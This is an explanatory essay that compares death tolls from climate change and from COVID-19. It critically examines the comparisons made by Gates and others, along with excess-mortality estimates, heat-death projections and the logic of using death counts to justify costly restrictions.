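# Comparing deaths from climate change and from pandemics as a guide to acceptable risk and costly restrictions

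## What the comparison claims and the measures it uses

People often argue about how much a society should give up to reduce a danger by comparing how many people different dangers kill. Since 2020 they have compared deaths from climate change with deaths from COVID-19, and deaths from COVID-19 with those from older, deadlier epidemics such as the Black Death. Some want to show that governments do too little about climate change, and others that governments did too much about COVID-19. Both arguments require a death count for each hazard and a rule for judging from those counts what costs are justified, and most of the problems are in the rule.

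### A fast hazard and a slow one

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China two weeks later. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alarm. There were then 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide, only 82 outside China (WHO, 2020). WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

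Governments then brought in restrictions, meaning compulsory measures to reduce contact between people, such as closures, gathering bans and stay-at-home orders. In *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies*, Hale, Angrist and colleagues coded the policies of more than 180 countries day by day and found that most governments moved to a high level of response within about two weeks in mid-March. In most countries this happened before the tenth death from COVID-19. By April, governments in more than 90 countries or territories had asked or ordered some 3.9 billion people, about half of the world's population, to stay at home. A general order to stay at home is called a lockdown. Many people also reduced their contacts without being ordered to, which is called voluntary distancing. At the peak of the school closures, more than 1.6 billion learners were out of school, according to the UNESCO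 figures in ReliefWeb's *One year into COVID-19 education disruption*.

By November 2026 governments had reported about 7.1 million deaths from COVID-19, and the true number is probably much higher.

Climate change kills more slowly than pandemics, and its deaths are harder to identify. Carbon dioxide and other gases from burning coal, oil and gas trap heat, which has warmed the planet. The warming level is the rise in global average temperature since 1850–1900. The extra heat kills some people directly. Others die because warming makes floods heavier, harvests poorer or malaria seasons longer. Hardly any death certificates list climate change, so researchers have to estimate how many deaths from ordinary causes would not have happened in a cooler world. *Call For New WHO Instrument To Address Climate-Driven Global Health Emergency* (Anderson, 2026) cites an estimate from the Lancet Countdown,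 an annual review of climate and health, that heat from human-driven warming killed nearly three million people between 2016 and 2023, or somewhat under 400,000 a year.

Action against the two hazards also takes effect on very different timescales. A government that closes schools in an epidemic can hope to see fewer infections within weeks, while closing coal plants mostly affects temperatures decades later, and most of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

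### The argument in steps

Bill Gates (2020), a large funder of global health, made an early version of the comparison in August 2020. He calculated that by 2060 climate change could kill as many people per 100,000 as COVID-19 was then killing, and he asked the world to act "with the same sense of urgency that we have for COVID-19". Mark Carney, then the UN envoy for climate action and finance, told the BBC in February 2021 that climate change would be "the equivalent of a coronavirus crisis every year" from the middle of the century. In Wits University's *Why the WHO must declare climate change a public health emergency* (2026), Nicholas Brink and three other public health specialists cite a forecast of 451,000 additional heat deaths between June 2026 and February 2027. They write that this is roughly the number of people who died of COVID-19 in its first six months, and they want WHO to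 give climate change the emergency status it gave the virus.

With the names taken out, the argument goes like this:

1. Hazard A killed a large number of people.
2. Society accepted costs C to limit A.
3. Hazard B kills as many people as A did, or more.
4. So society should accept costs C to limit B.

A reader who thinks that costs on the scale of 2020 would be absurd as a response to climate change can keep the first three lines unchanged and write a different fourth one: society should not accept C for B, so it should have refused C for A. The death counts support, at most, the conditional that if C was right for A, then C is right for B. Someone confident that the restrictions were right will conclude that C is right for the climate (modus ponens), while someone confident that C would be wrong for the climate will conclude that the restrictions were wrong (modus tollens). The counts don't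 favour either inference, so the verdict depends on what the reader already believed about one of the two cases.

People who compare COVID-19 with the great plagues can make the same backward argument. Plague killed a far larger share of the population and societies carried on, so, by this argument, COVID-19 did not justify the costs of 2020.

The second line also has a gap. It says that society accepted C, but the conclusion is about what society should do. The argument therefore also needs the claim that society was right to accept C, or at least knew what it was doing. The findings of Hale and colleagues make this harder to assume. Most governments acted before they had a sizeable local toll, so they were responding to a forecast or to each other. Hale and colleagues think that countries may have watched their neighbours and reacted in concert.

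### Death tolls and preventable deaths

Even if someone repairs that gap, the argument still lacks the premise that effort should be proportionate to the death toll. Supporters of the comparison rarely state this premise, though some come close. Wits University's *Call for the WHO to declare the climate crisis a public health emergency* (2026) describes a letter in *The Lancet* whose signatories want a response "proportionate to the scale of the threat".

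A higher death toll does not always mean that a measure will prevent more deaths. If a hazard kills D people and a measure prevents a fraction *e* of those deaths, the measure saves *e* × D lives. When D is larger, the measure saves more lives unless *e* is smaller by at least the same factor.

Suppose hazard A kills 10,000 people a year and hazard B kills 100,000. A programme costing $1 billion a year would prevent 5,000 of the deaths from A, at $200,000 each. The best available programme against B also costs $1 billion a year but would prevent only 500 deaths, at $2 million each. Assume that spending part of the money on either programme saves a proportionate part of the lives. If a government with $1.1 billion divides it in proportion to the death tolls, B gets $1 billion and A gets $100 million, and the government saves 500 people from each, or 1,000 in all. If it pays for A's programme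 in full and spends the remaining $100 million on B, it saves 5,050. Saving the most lives therefore means giving less than a tenth of the money to B, the hazard with the larger toll.

The toll still matters in this example because it limits how many lives any measure could save and affects how much it is worth paying to look for new measures. Suppose $100 million of research has a one-in-ten chance of finding a nearly free way to prevent a tenth of the deaths from a hazard. The expected saving is 1,000 lives a year for B and 100 for A. So a large toll that is hard to reduce is a good reason to spend on research, even though it is a poor reason to spend on existing treatments. This seems to be the best use of the comparison, and it is close to what Gates wanted, since his article is mostly a plea for new clean-energy technology.

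Climate change is not like hazard B in any simple way, because some measures against it work well and others barely work. Gates gave an example of one that barely works by treating the 2020 shutdown as a climate policy. The International Energy Agency expected emissions to fall by about 8 percent that year, from the equivalent of 51 billion tons of carbon to about 47 billion. In the United States, the economic cost came to between $3,200 and $5,400 per ton avoided, while many economists put the damage at $100 per ton. The calculation is deliberately unfair to the shutdown, since its purpose was not to cut emissions and the infections it prevented are left out. But it shows that C cannot mean the same measures for both hazards. At most, C can mean a similar amount of money or political effort.

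The available measures were also easier to name for the pandemic than for climate change. According to a 2020 commentary on the blog Informed Comment, governments that spring had a short list: get people to wash more, travel less and isolate to some degree. The commentary called possible solutions to climate change "bewilderingly complex" and noted that experts disagreed about the cheapest way to cut emissions. Carney made a related point when he said that nobody can self-isolate from the climate. Climate deaths are not necessarily less preventable overall, but how preventable they are has to be worked out measure by measure, and comparing death tolls leaves that out.

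In 2021 Caleb Dresser, an emergency physician in Boston, wrote that Carney was "probably correct" about relative scale, but that "simply comparing numbers does not present a path forward". He also worried that asking which problem is worse could pull resources away from either of them. He compared costs instead, noting that decarbonising the United States power grid would cost $4.5 trillion, less than the $5.3 trillion the country had provided in emergency relief. This comparison is fairer because it ties the money to a particular measure. Even so, the sums aren't quite alike, since much of the relief moved money between people, while building a grid uses up labour and materials.

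### The measures

Death totals are hard to compare across years because populations grow and periods differ in length. Gates therefore used a death rate, the number of deaths per 100,000 people per year, which corrects for both. When he wrote, more than 600,000 people had died of COVID-19, or about 8 in every 100,000, and he put the annual rate at 14 per 100,000.

The 2026 comparison looks different when its death counts are converted to annual rates in the same way. The forecast of 451,000 heat deaths covers nine months and a world population of about 8.3 billion, which gives roughly 7 deaths per 100,000 people per year. COVID-19 killed the same number in six months, when the population was 7.8 billion, which gives roughly 12. The COVID-19 death rate was therefore more than one and a half times the forecast rate for heat.

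Excess deaths are the deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal period. If a country usually has 50,000 deaths in a winter and this winter has 58,000, it has 8,000 excess deaths, whatever causes doctors recorded on the death certificates. The number includes people who died of an undiagnosed infection and people who died because hospitals were full. It also falls when fewer people die on the roads because people are staying home.

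"Expected" involves a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy or without the hazard, and the choice of counterfactual can completely change a comparison. A count of COVID-19 deaths compares the world with one that had no virus. Judging whether the restrictions were worth it requires the larger number of people who would have died if governments had done nothing and nobody had stayed at home. Climate projections usually describe what will happen on a given path of emissions, so setting the COVID-19 toll beside a high-emissions projection for 2100 compares deaths that occurred despite a huge response with deaths that would occur if the response were weak. Dresser's figure of up to 5.8 million climate deaths a year in 2100 assumes high emissions and substantial adaptation, and he notes that it changes dramatically under other assumptions.

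The 2026 heat forecast covers a season with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises temperatures in many places. Some of the forecast deaths might therefore have happened even without climate change.

Life-years lost are the years that people who died would otherwise have been expected to live. If 1,000 people die at an age when they could expect 8 more years, the loss is 8,000 life-years. If 1,000 small children die who could expect 70 more, the loss is 70,000. Age at death affects comparisons within climate change as well as between hazards, because heatwaves kill mostly older people, while malaria and malnutrition kill many young children. Economists also put a price on risk using the value per statistical life (VSL), the amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Alternatively, they count health in quality-adjusted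 life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health.

### Two meanings of "acceptable"

"Acceptable risk" can mean a risk that people do tolerate or one that they ought to tolerate. Surveys, votes and behaviour are evidence of what people tolerate, but it takes a moral argument to show what they ought to tolerate. People making the comparison can easily confuse the two meanings. For example, "We live with deaths from climate change" describes behaviour, but people use it as if it settled whether we ought to tolerate those deaths, or an equal number from a virus.

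If people know about a risk, could reduce it by accepting a known burden, and choose not to, their choice is some evidence that the burden is too great. These conditions mostly fail for climate deaths, because people can't be said to tolerate deaths that they don't know climate change caused. A New York Times column, posted on the site of EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, raises the question of how small a toll would have to be "to seem acceptable". It also cites the biologist Colin Carlson, who estimated that warming had killed four million people since 2000 and believes that "vanishingly few" of their families knew that climate change was the cause.

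The conditions also fail when one group makes the choice and another bears the risk. Gates expects climate change to raise death rates most in poor countries near or below the Equator, and he points out that the people there did the least to cause it. Richer countries' tolerance of those deaths is weak evidence that anyone should tolerate them.

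## How deaths from climate change and from COVID-19 are counted

Governments reported only about a third of the deaths in WHO's current estimate of the COVID-19 toll. Statisticians estimated the rest, so the toll is less solid than it looks beside the climate toll.

### COVID-19: from positive tests to excess deaths

The simplest count of COVID-19 deaths includes only confirmed ones. A patient tests positive and dies, the hospital tells the health ministry, and the ministry reports the total to WHO. Someone who dies at home without a test is not counted. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) also point out in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that countries differ in how well they diagnose the disease and in when their doctors certify it as the cause of death.

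Death certificates can add cases that a doctor recognised without a test, but only where doctors fill them in and someone collects them. According to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026*, about 61 million people died in 2023, and countries sent WHO a cause of death for only 21 million of them. Excluding vague entries left a usable cause for about 12 million, or a fifth of all deaths.

Excess deaths get round this problem. Researchers estimate them in four steps:

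1. Collect weekly or monthly deaths from all causes for several years before 2020.
2. Use the trend and the seasons in those years to work out how many people would normally have died in each month of the pandemic.
3. Subtract this expected number from the number who did die.
4. For countries without good records, predict the excess with a model built on the countries that have them.

In May 2022, WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* estimated the total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. This was 9.5 million more than governments had reported, according to UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19*.

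Another study, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, covered 191 countries and territories, using all-cause death records for 74 and modelled estimates for the rest. It calculated expected deaths by combining six models, giving more weight to those that best predicted data withheld from them. It also excluded periods with heatwaves so that heat deaths would not be counted as pandemic deaths. The resulting estimate was 18.2 million excess deaths, with a range of 17.1 to 19.6 million.

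The two ranges don't overlap, even though both teams were estimating the same thing over the same two years. Each range covers the uncertainty within one team's method but not the chance that the method itself is inaccurate. The world would normally have had about 58 million deaths a year, so a 1 percent error in that expected number changes the estimate of annual excess deaths by nearly 600,000.

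In May 2026, WHO revised its figures and estimated 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021 and fell to 3.3 million by 2023. WHO's 2022 estimate covered only 2020 and 2021, and adding two more years accounts for most of the increase. WHO says that deaths in 2021 were 17.9 percent above the expected number, which implies about 58 million expected deaths. Deaths in 2020 were 6.2 percent above expected, or roughly 3.5 million excess deaths. Excess deaths for the two years therefore total about 14 million, slightly below the 2022 central estimate and well within its range.

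WHO thinks that indirect deaths, such as those from disrupted health care, made up a high share of the unreported death toll in 2020. The virus caused some of this disruption by filling hospitals, and restrictions may have caused some too, so excess deaths are not a count of deaths from the virus alone.

### Climate change: from daily temperature to deaths in 2100

The most detailed projection of climate deaths comes from the Climate Impact Lab, a group of economists and climate scientists. Its paper *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2022) starts with annual death statistics for districts in 40 countries and compares years with more very hot or very cold days to milder years in the same district. If deaths tend to rise in years with more days above 35 °C, the size of the rise shows how deadly each extra hot day is.

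The result is a U-shaped curve, with death rates lowest on mild days and higher on very cold and very hot days, especially among people over 64. The curve is flatter in places that are richer or more used to heat. The Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (2020), a press release for an earlier version, compares two rich American cities. A day above 35 °C adds half as much to the annual death rate in Houston, where people are used to the heat, as in Seattle.

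Many of the hottest and poorest countries have no usable death records, so Carleton and colleagues used income and climate to predict how deaths there vary with temperature. They estimate that an extra day at 35 °C is about 50 percent deadlier for older people in regions without data. They acknowledge that the prediction relies on comparing different places, so it shows an association and not necessarily a cause. For example, a poor city that becomes as rich as Houston may not become as well protected from heat.

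They then divided the world into 24,378 regions and combined the curves with projections of climate, population and income. For each region they compared two versions of the future:

effect of climate change = *f*(*b*(future income, future climate), future weather) − *f*(*b*(future income, present climate), present weather)

Here *f* is the risk of death and *b* is everything people do to protect themselves, such as buying air conditioning or staying indoors. Income is at its future level on both sides, because people will get richer and buy some protection whether or not the world warms. The difference between them therefore excludes the lives that growth would have saved anyway. It measures the effect of different weather on the risk of death, minus the reduction from any extra protection people adopt because of the new climate. Leaving out income growth and adaptation would roughly triple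 the projected toll.

Under high emissions, their average estimate for the end of the century is 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people per year, similar to the current death rate from all cancers. The middle half of their estimates runs from 6 to 101. Under moderate emissions, the Climate Impact Lab release gives 11 deaths per 100,000.

Some often-repeated figures from 2020 do not match the published article. The release described 399 million death records from 41 countries with 55 percent of the world's population. The article has 40 countries and 38 percent, a difference about the size of India or China's population. The central estimate of 73 deaths per 100,000 did not change. EPIC's (2020) summary of the same working paper gives 85 and 14 deaths per 100,000 instead of 73 and 11. The larger numbers probably include the cost of adaptation, which the study can convert into an equivalent number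 of deaths. If so, the extra 12 per 100,000 in the high scenario represent spending on adaptation, and the 85 is not comparable with a count of deaths.

### The high scenario now looks unlikely

The high-emissions path, RCP8.5, leads to about 4.8 °C of warming by 2100, according to EPIC. Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone (2026) chose a much cooler path in *Human Health*, a newer Climate Impact Lab report. They note that the UN Environment Programme and two independent research groups all expect roughly 3 °C under current policies and technology trends, with about 2.1 °C in 2050.

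The estimate of 73 deaths per 100,000 is for a world almost 2 °C hotter than most analysts now expect. That much warming is possible, since the climate could be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the central estimates suggest. But it is a bad case, and writers who present it as what will happen without new policies are wrong. The toll for 3 °C of warming in 2100 should fall between the moderate and high scenarios, probably nearer the moderate one, because each additional degree adds more deaths than the one before.

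For 2050, Grover-Kopec and colleagues project a net increase of 1.4 deaths per 100,000, or roughly 130,000 deaths a year. Without income growth, the increase would be 10.7 per 100,000. Economic growth prevents almost nine tenths of these deaths, so many more people will die if poor countries grow more slowly than the model assumes.

The small average hides very large differences. They project 68 extra deaths per 100,000 in Niger and 51 in Pakistan, while in the Scandinavian countries the rate falls by more than 70. Across low-income and lower-middle-income countries the toll is about 391,000 extra deaths a year. (They also list 39,000 extra deaths in richer countries, which is hard to square with their finding that the average death rate there falls by about 4 per 100,000.)

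### One death per 4,434 tonnes

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, asked how many deaths one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes. Bressler looked at 100 studies and picked three that came close to giving a global projection. They were a 2014 WHO report, a 2019 version of the Climate Impact Lab study and a 2017 article in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. Giving each study equal weight, Bressler fitted a curve through their central estimates:

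δ(*T*) = β₁*T* + β₂*T*²

In this formula *T* is the warming level and δ is the percentage rise in the world's death rate. At 4.1 °C of warming, δ is 3.8 percent. Because of the squared term, each further tenth of a degree causes more deaths than the one before.

Bressler then added one tonne of 2020 emissions to a standard model of the economy and the climate. For every year until 2100, he multiplied the extra warming from that tonne by the slope of the curve at that year's temperature, the world's population and its normal death rate. Adding up the years gives 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about as much as 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes.

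A million tonnes would therefore cause 226 deaths by 2100. Five of them would come between 2046 and 2050, and 40 in the last five years of the century, when the model projects 4 °C of warming. The result depends heavily on how much the world warms, and therefore on everyone else's emissions. If the world holds warming to 2.4 °C, the same curve gives one death per 9,318 tonnes, and total deaths by 2100 fall from 83 million to 9 million.

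Bressler's estimates for a million tonnes range from 171 deaths prevented, because winters would be milder, to 678 deaths caused. The central estimate doesn't independently support the Climate Impact Lab's findings, because the Lab's study supplied a third of Bressler's curve. Bressler counted only the effects of temperature. Too few global projections of infectious disease, war, food supply and flooding were good enough to use, so the true number of deaths per tonne could well be higher.

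### Should fewer cold deaths count?

Temperature modelers agree that warming prevents some deaths from cold, but disagree about how many and whether to subtract them from heat deaths. The 2014 WHO report did not subtract them. According to Bressler, it relied on the UN climate panel's conclusion that the harm from more extreme heat greatly outweighs the benefit of fewer cold days. Carleton and colleagues do subtract them, so in the high scenario Berlin's death rate falls by 15 percent by the end of the century, while that of Accra, Ghana, rises by 17 percent.

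Many winter deaths come from flu and other infections that spread in winter only partly because of the cold. If a statistical model wrongly attributes some of these deaths to cold, the subtraction will include too many lives saved by milder winters.

The balance also changes with time. Our World in Data's *How many people die from extreme temperatures* reports projections that temperature deaths in Spain will fall slightly until warming nears 2 °C, then rise. In Brazil and South Africa, they fall until 2050 but are rising by the end of the century. A count that ends in 2050 can therefore accurately show a benefit for countries that are harmed later.

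It makes sense to subtract the deaths from cold that warming prevents when estimating how many people it kills on balance, since a life saved counts as much as a life lost. But the net figure is a poor guide to whether the risk is acceptable. The people who gain are mostly in cold, rich countries, and their gains don't help the people who die, mostly in hot, poor ones.

### Heat deaths today

The Lancet Countdown's *2025 Report* (2025) estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year in the most recent decade of data, or about one a minute, according to Health Policy Watch's *Climate change is here and it's killing millions*. The rate of heat deaths has risen by 23 percent since the 1990s. The 2026 edition found heat deaths at a record high, according to Cockerill's *Heat Deaths Reach Record High* (2026), and WHO's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown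 warns* (2026) adds that they are increasing faster than a decade ago.

The figure of 546,000 includes all heat deaths, even those that would have happened in a cooler world, and does not subtract the deaths that milder winters prevent. To estimate climate change's share, researchers in a study described in Grist's *How many people has climate change killed already?* used about 30 million death records to work out how deadly heat was in each place. They then modelled how much cooler those places would have been without human emissions and recalculated the deaths. The difference was 37 percent of heat deaths between 1991 and 2018.

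The Lancet Countdown estimate that Anderson cites, nearly three million deaths from human-driven warming between 2016 and 2023, implies a share closer to two thirds. The gap is partly due to later years being hotter, and the methods also differ. Health Policy Watch also reports that 84 percent of the heatwave days people experienced between 2020 and 2024 would not have occurred without climate change. That percentage cannot be applied to deaths, because many people die on hot days that are not part of a heatwave.

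### Fewer disaster deaths, and the claim of a billion

Sceptics often respond to these numbers by pointing out, correctly, that deaths from disasters have fallen over the long term. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, counted about 170 deaths a day from weather, climate and water disasters in the 1970s and 1980s and about 40 a day in the 2010s, even though the population was much larger by then. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. Cyclone Amphan hit the same region in 2020 and killed fewer than 200, largely because forecasters predicted it and the authorities evacuated millions of people.

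This is good evidence that protection can outpace a growing hazard, and it makes the Climate Impact Lab's assumptions about adaptation easier to believe. But it is weak evidence that warming does no harm, because the toll might have fallen further without warming. Disasters also kill far fewer people than heat does, at forty a day, or about 15,000 a year, compared with more than half a million a year from heat. Grover-Kopec and colleagues calculate that about ten times as many people live with several very hot days a year as with tropical cyclones.

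At the other extreme, Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC that 2 °C of warming would kill roughly a billion people. The EPIC column traces this claim to a paper by an engineer and a musicologist and says experts quickly pointed out its flaws. The paper used a rule of thumb that burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon kills one future person. By that rule, burning a trillion tonnes, roughly enough to cause 2 °C of warming, would kill a billion people.

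The rule is close to Bressler's figure. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the rule means one death per 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But Bressler's figure can't be multiplied by everything humanity has ever burned, because it is for one extra tonne in a world heading for 4.1 °C, where each addition does more damage than the last. Bressler's total for that world is 83 million deaths, a twelfth of Hallam's number. For a moderate emissions path, the EPIC column gives about 40 million deaths by the end of the century, based on the Climate Impact Lab's research. A billion deaths would require famine, war or social collapse on a scale that none of these models includes. That is possible, but the paper didn't show that it would happen.

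### What separates the two tolls

COVID-19 deaths have already happened. Analysts disagree about the baseline and about countries with poor records, but their estimates for 2020 and 2021 differ by only about a fifth. Most of the climate toll is a projection that depends on future emissions, incomes and technology. Even within a single emissions scenario, the top of Carleton and colleagues' middle range is about 17 times the bottom. This uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring the projection, since the toll could be much higher than the average as well as lower. But comparing a single climate toll with the COVID-19 toll means choosing one of many possible futures.

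The pandemic was also a single event with a peak, while climate deaths continue every year, so any comparison depends heavily on the time window. COVID-19 killed about 130 people per 100,000 in 2021 and an average of about 70 per 100,000 a year from 2020 to 2023. That average is about the same as the high-emissions projection for climate deaths in 2100. Spread over the rest of the century, the 22.1 million deaths from those four years come to about 3 per 100,000 a year, which is below even the moderate projection of 11. Gates and others compared annual rates, which is reasonable, but a pandemic's death rate falls after a few years, while the rate from climate change may keep rising for decades.

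Differences in the ages of the people who died are the hardest to summarise. COVID-19, like heat, mostly killed older people, some of whom had little time left. Carleton and colleagues used annual totals, so a death that heat brings forward by a few weeks within the same year mostly drops out of their results, though estimates built from daily deaths can include it. WHO's 2014 projection of about 250,000 climate deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 included 95,000 from childhood undernutrition and only 38,000 from heat among the elderly. A climate toll made up largely of undernourished children would involve far more life-years lost than a COVID-19 toll of the same size.

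The estimated cost of deaths from climate change can depend heavily on how economists value them. In the 2019 version of the Climate Impact Lab study, the deaths from one tonne of carbon dioxide cost about $38 when the researchers counted life-years and valued them according to local income. Bressler notes that the cost rose to $149 for the same number of deaths when they gave every life the same value everywhere.

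## Studies that put climate deaths and COVID-19 deaths on one scale

At least three direct comparisons of the two tolls have received wide attention: Bill Gates's 2020 article, a study of heat in 38 cities, and a study of England and Wales during the pandemic. In all three, the climate or weather toll is close to or above the COVID-19 toll, at least in some places or some future years. That result depends heavily on which deaths each comparison includes on each side.

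### "Five times as deadly"

Gates got his COVID-19 rate of 14 deaths per 100,000 by scaling up the deaths that governments had reported by late July 2020. He compared it with projections from the Climate Impact Lab, which implied 14 extra deaths per 100,000 by 2060, and 73 by 2100 if emissions kept growing quickly. He concluded that climate change could be "five times as deadly" as COVID-19 by the end of the century.

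The COVID-19 rate includes only reported deaths, while the climate rate includes every extra death that a statistical model predicts.

The fair comparison for the climate rate is with excess deaths. WHO's 2022 estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 comes to about 95 per 100,000 people a year in a population of 7.8 billion (85 to 106 using WHO's range). Even in the high-emissions scenario, the projected climate rate for 2100 is about three quarters of the pandemic rate, rather than five times that rate, and the projected rate for 2060 is about a seventh of it.

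Gates could not have known in August 2020, seven months into the pandemic, that 2021 would be about three times as deadly as 2020. But turning the first months of an epidemic into an annual rate means forecasting that the coming months will be like them, and there was little reason to expect that.

When he compared economic costs, he assumed that a shock like COVID-19 comes once every ten years and spread its cost over the decade, so a loss of 7 to 10 percent of American GDP became 0.7 to 1 percent a year. That is roughly what models projected for climate damage in 2030. He did not spread the deaths this way. If he had, and had used WHO's later total of 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, the COVID-19 rate would have been about 28 per 100,000 a year.

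| How to measure the COVID-19 death rate | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Climate rate in 2100, high emissions (73), as a multiple | Climate rate in 2100, lower emissions (10), as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths to July 2020, scaled to a year | 14 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | 95 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Excess deaths, 2020–2023 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Excess deaths, 2020–2023, once every ten years | 28 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

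The last row is the right one for judging which hazard kills more people in the long run, if pandemics this bad come every ten years. The second row is better for comparing a typical year of climate deaths in 2100 with the worst of the pandemic.

The figure of 73 depends just as much on assumptions. The Climate Impact Lab projects 221 extra deaths per 100,000 if people get no richer and do nothing more to protect themselves from heat. Income growth lowers this to 104, and adaptation lowers it further to 73. Compared with the rate of 95 in 2020 and 2021, climate change is more than twice as deadly without growth or adaptation, about equally deadly with growth alone, and less deadly with both.

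Climate researchers have also stopped using the emissions path behind the figure of 73. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes the designers of the new scenarios, who call the old high emissions levels "implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 on the new highest path, so a toll near 73 is still possible, though unlikely. Gates's claim about 2060 has held up worse, since the Climate Impact Lab's newer projection for 2050 is only a tenth of the rate he gave.

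Gates argued for urgency by writing that losses from climate change would be "on par" with the pandemic's and would recur regularly. For deaths, that is about right for the end of the century if emissions are very high, but wrong for 2060. His case for investing early in clean energy would hold even if climate change were no deadlier than COVID-19, because it depends only on the climate toll being large, which his figures support.

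### Gates again, five years later

Gates (2025) used death tolls to argue almost the reverse in *Three tough truths about climate*, an October 2025 memo to delegates at that year's UN climate summit. He wrote that climate change will not be the biggest threat to most poor people, because poverty and disease will kill more of them. He put deaths from poverty-related health problems at about 8 million a year and heat deaths at about 500,000, and added that cold kills nearly ten times as many people as heat.

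The ranking looks right for the next few decades. The Climate Impact Lab's 391,000 extra deaths a year across low-income and lower-middle-income countries in 2050 are about a twentieth of Gates's 8 million. The categories overlap, because Gates's list of diseases includes malaria and diarrhoea, and warming lengthens malaria seasons and worsens the floods that spread diarrhoea. But the overlap would have to be very large to change the ranking.

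Gates supports his argument with the doubtful claim that heat deaths have been falling for some time, mainly because more people can afford air conditioning. The Lancet Countdown finds that they have been rising. Its latest estimate is a record 710,000 heat deaths in 2023, over 70% of them due to human-caused climate change, according to Global Issues' *Record heat-related deaths in 2023, WHO-partnered report finds* (2026).

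The memo also gives two rules for setting priorities, which can conflict. Gates wants the world to deal with disease and extreme weather "in proportion to the suffering they cause" and to spend each dollar where it does the most good. Most of his evidence supports the second rule. He calculates that Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, a little more than $1,000 for each. That cost per death prevented is a much better argument for funding vaccines than the figure of 8 million deaths, and it would still be a good one if disease killed fewer people than heat.

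### How many years of heat equal one year of COVID-19

Gates compared world averages, while Batibeniz, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid climate action is needed*, compared 38 cities in 34 countries. They used records from 1991 to 2019 to estimate how the risk of death rises on hot days in each city. They then applied that relationship to temperatures from 31 climate models at four warming levels, from 1 °C to 3 °C, to estimate the share of each city's deaths that heat would cause in an average year.

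For COVID-19 they took the share of all deaths that governments attributed to the virus in 2020 or 2021, whichever was worse. Their measure is one share divided by the other:

*N* = (COVID-19's share of deaths in its worst year) ÷ (heat's share of deaths in an average year)

In their example, heat causes 1 percent of deaths every year and COVID-19 caused 20 percent in one year. *N* is 20, because heat takes twenty years to kill as many people as COVID-19 did in one. A lower *N* means heat is more serious relative to the virus.

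In Batibeniz and colleagues' average case, which is the median of the climate models, *N* for New York is 11 at 1 °C of warming and 3 at 3 °C. In their worst case, *N* is 5 at 1 °C. At 3 °C it is 1, meaning that heat would kill as many people every year as the virus did in its worst year.

The abstract gives the main result as heat deaths exceeding annual COVID-19 deaths "in less than ten years" in half of the cities at 3 °C. The ten years are a value of *N*. In a city where *N* is 10, heat in a typical year at that warming level kills a tenth as many people as COVID-19 did in its worst year. The abstract's wording could be misread as a forecast that heat will overtake the virus by the mid-2030s.

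"Half of these cities" is also the worst case. The number of cities where *N* is 10 or less is as follows:

| Warming level | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| 1.5 °C | 6 of 38 | 9 of 38 |
| 2 °C | 7 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 3 °C | 12 of 38 | 19 of 38 |

At 3 °C the average case gives 12 cities, or just under a third. (The counts may be off by a few. The cities that Batibeniz and colleagues name as examples in the average case imply at least eight at 2 °C, not seven.)

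The two cities that already qualify at 1 °C are Sydney and Tokyo. Their *N* is low mostly because Australia and Japan had few COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. Heat therefore looks unusually dangerous in a country that kept the virus out. Any COVID-19 deaths that restrictions prevented also make heat look worse by comparison.

Batibeniz and colleagues had no consistent COVID-19 counts for cities, so they used each country's average, or the state's or province's for some cities in the United States and Canada. They acknowledge that the virus was substantially deadlier in large cities than in small places and that governments missed many deaths. Using averages and missing deaths both make the COVID-19 share, and therefore *N*, too low.

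They also assumed that people would stay as vulnerable to heat as they were between 1991 and 2019, which probably overstates future deaths from heat. The Climate Impact Lab's drop from 221 to 73 deaths per 100,000 suggests that the overstatement could be large, although much of that drop comes from poor countries getting richer, which would matter less in New York. But they left out population ageing, which will make cities more vulnerable.

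Their heat deaths, like the Lancet Countdown's total, also include those that would have happened in a cooler climate. New York's figures allow a rough estimate of the deaths that warming adds. If *N* is 11 at 1 °C and 3 at 3 °C, annual heat deaths equal one eleventh of a year's COVID-19 deaths at 1 °C of warming and one third at 3 °C. The extra 2 °C therefore adds about a quarter of a year's COVID-19 deaths annually, so the additional deaths would take about four years to match one year of COVID-19. This estimate doesn't account for any lives that milder winters would save.

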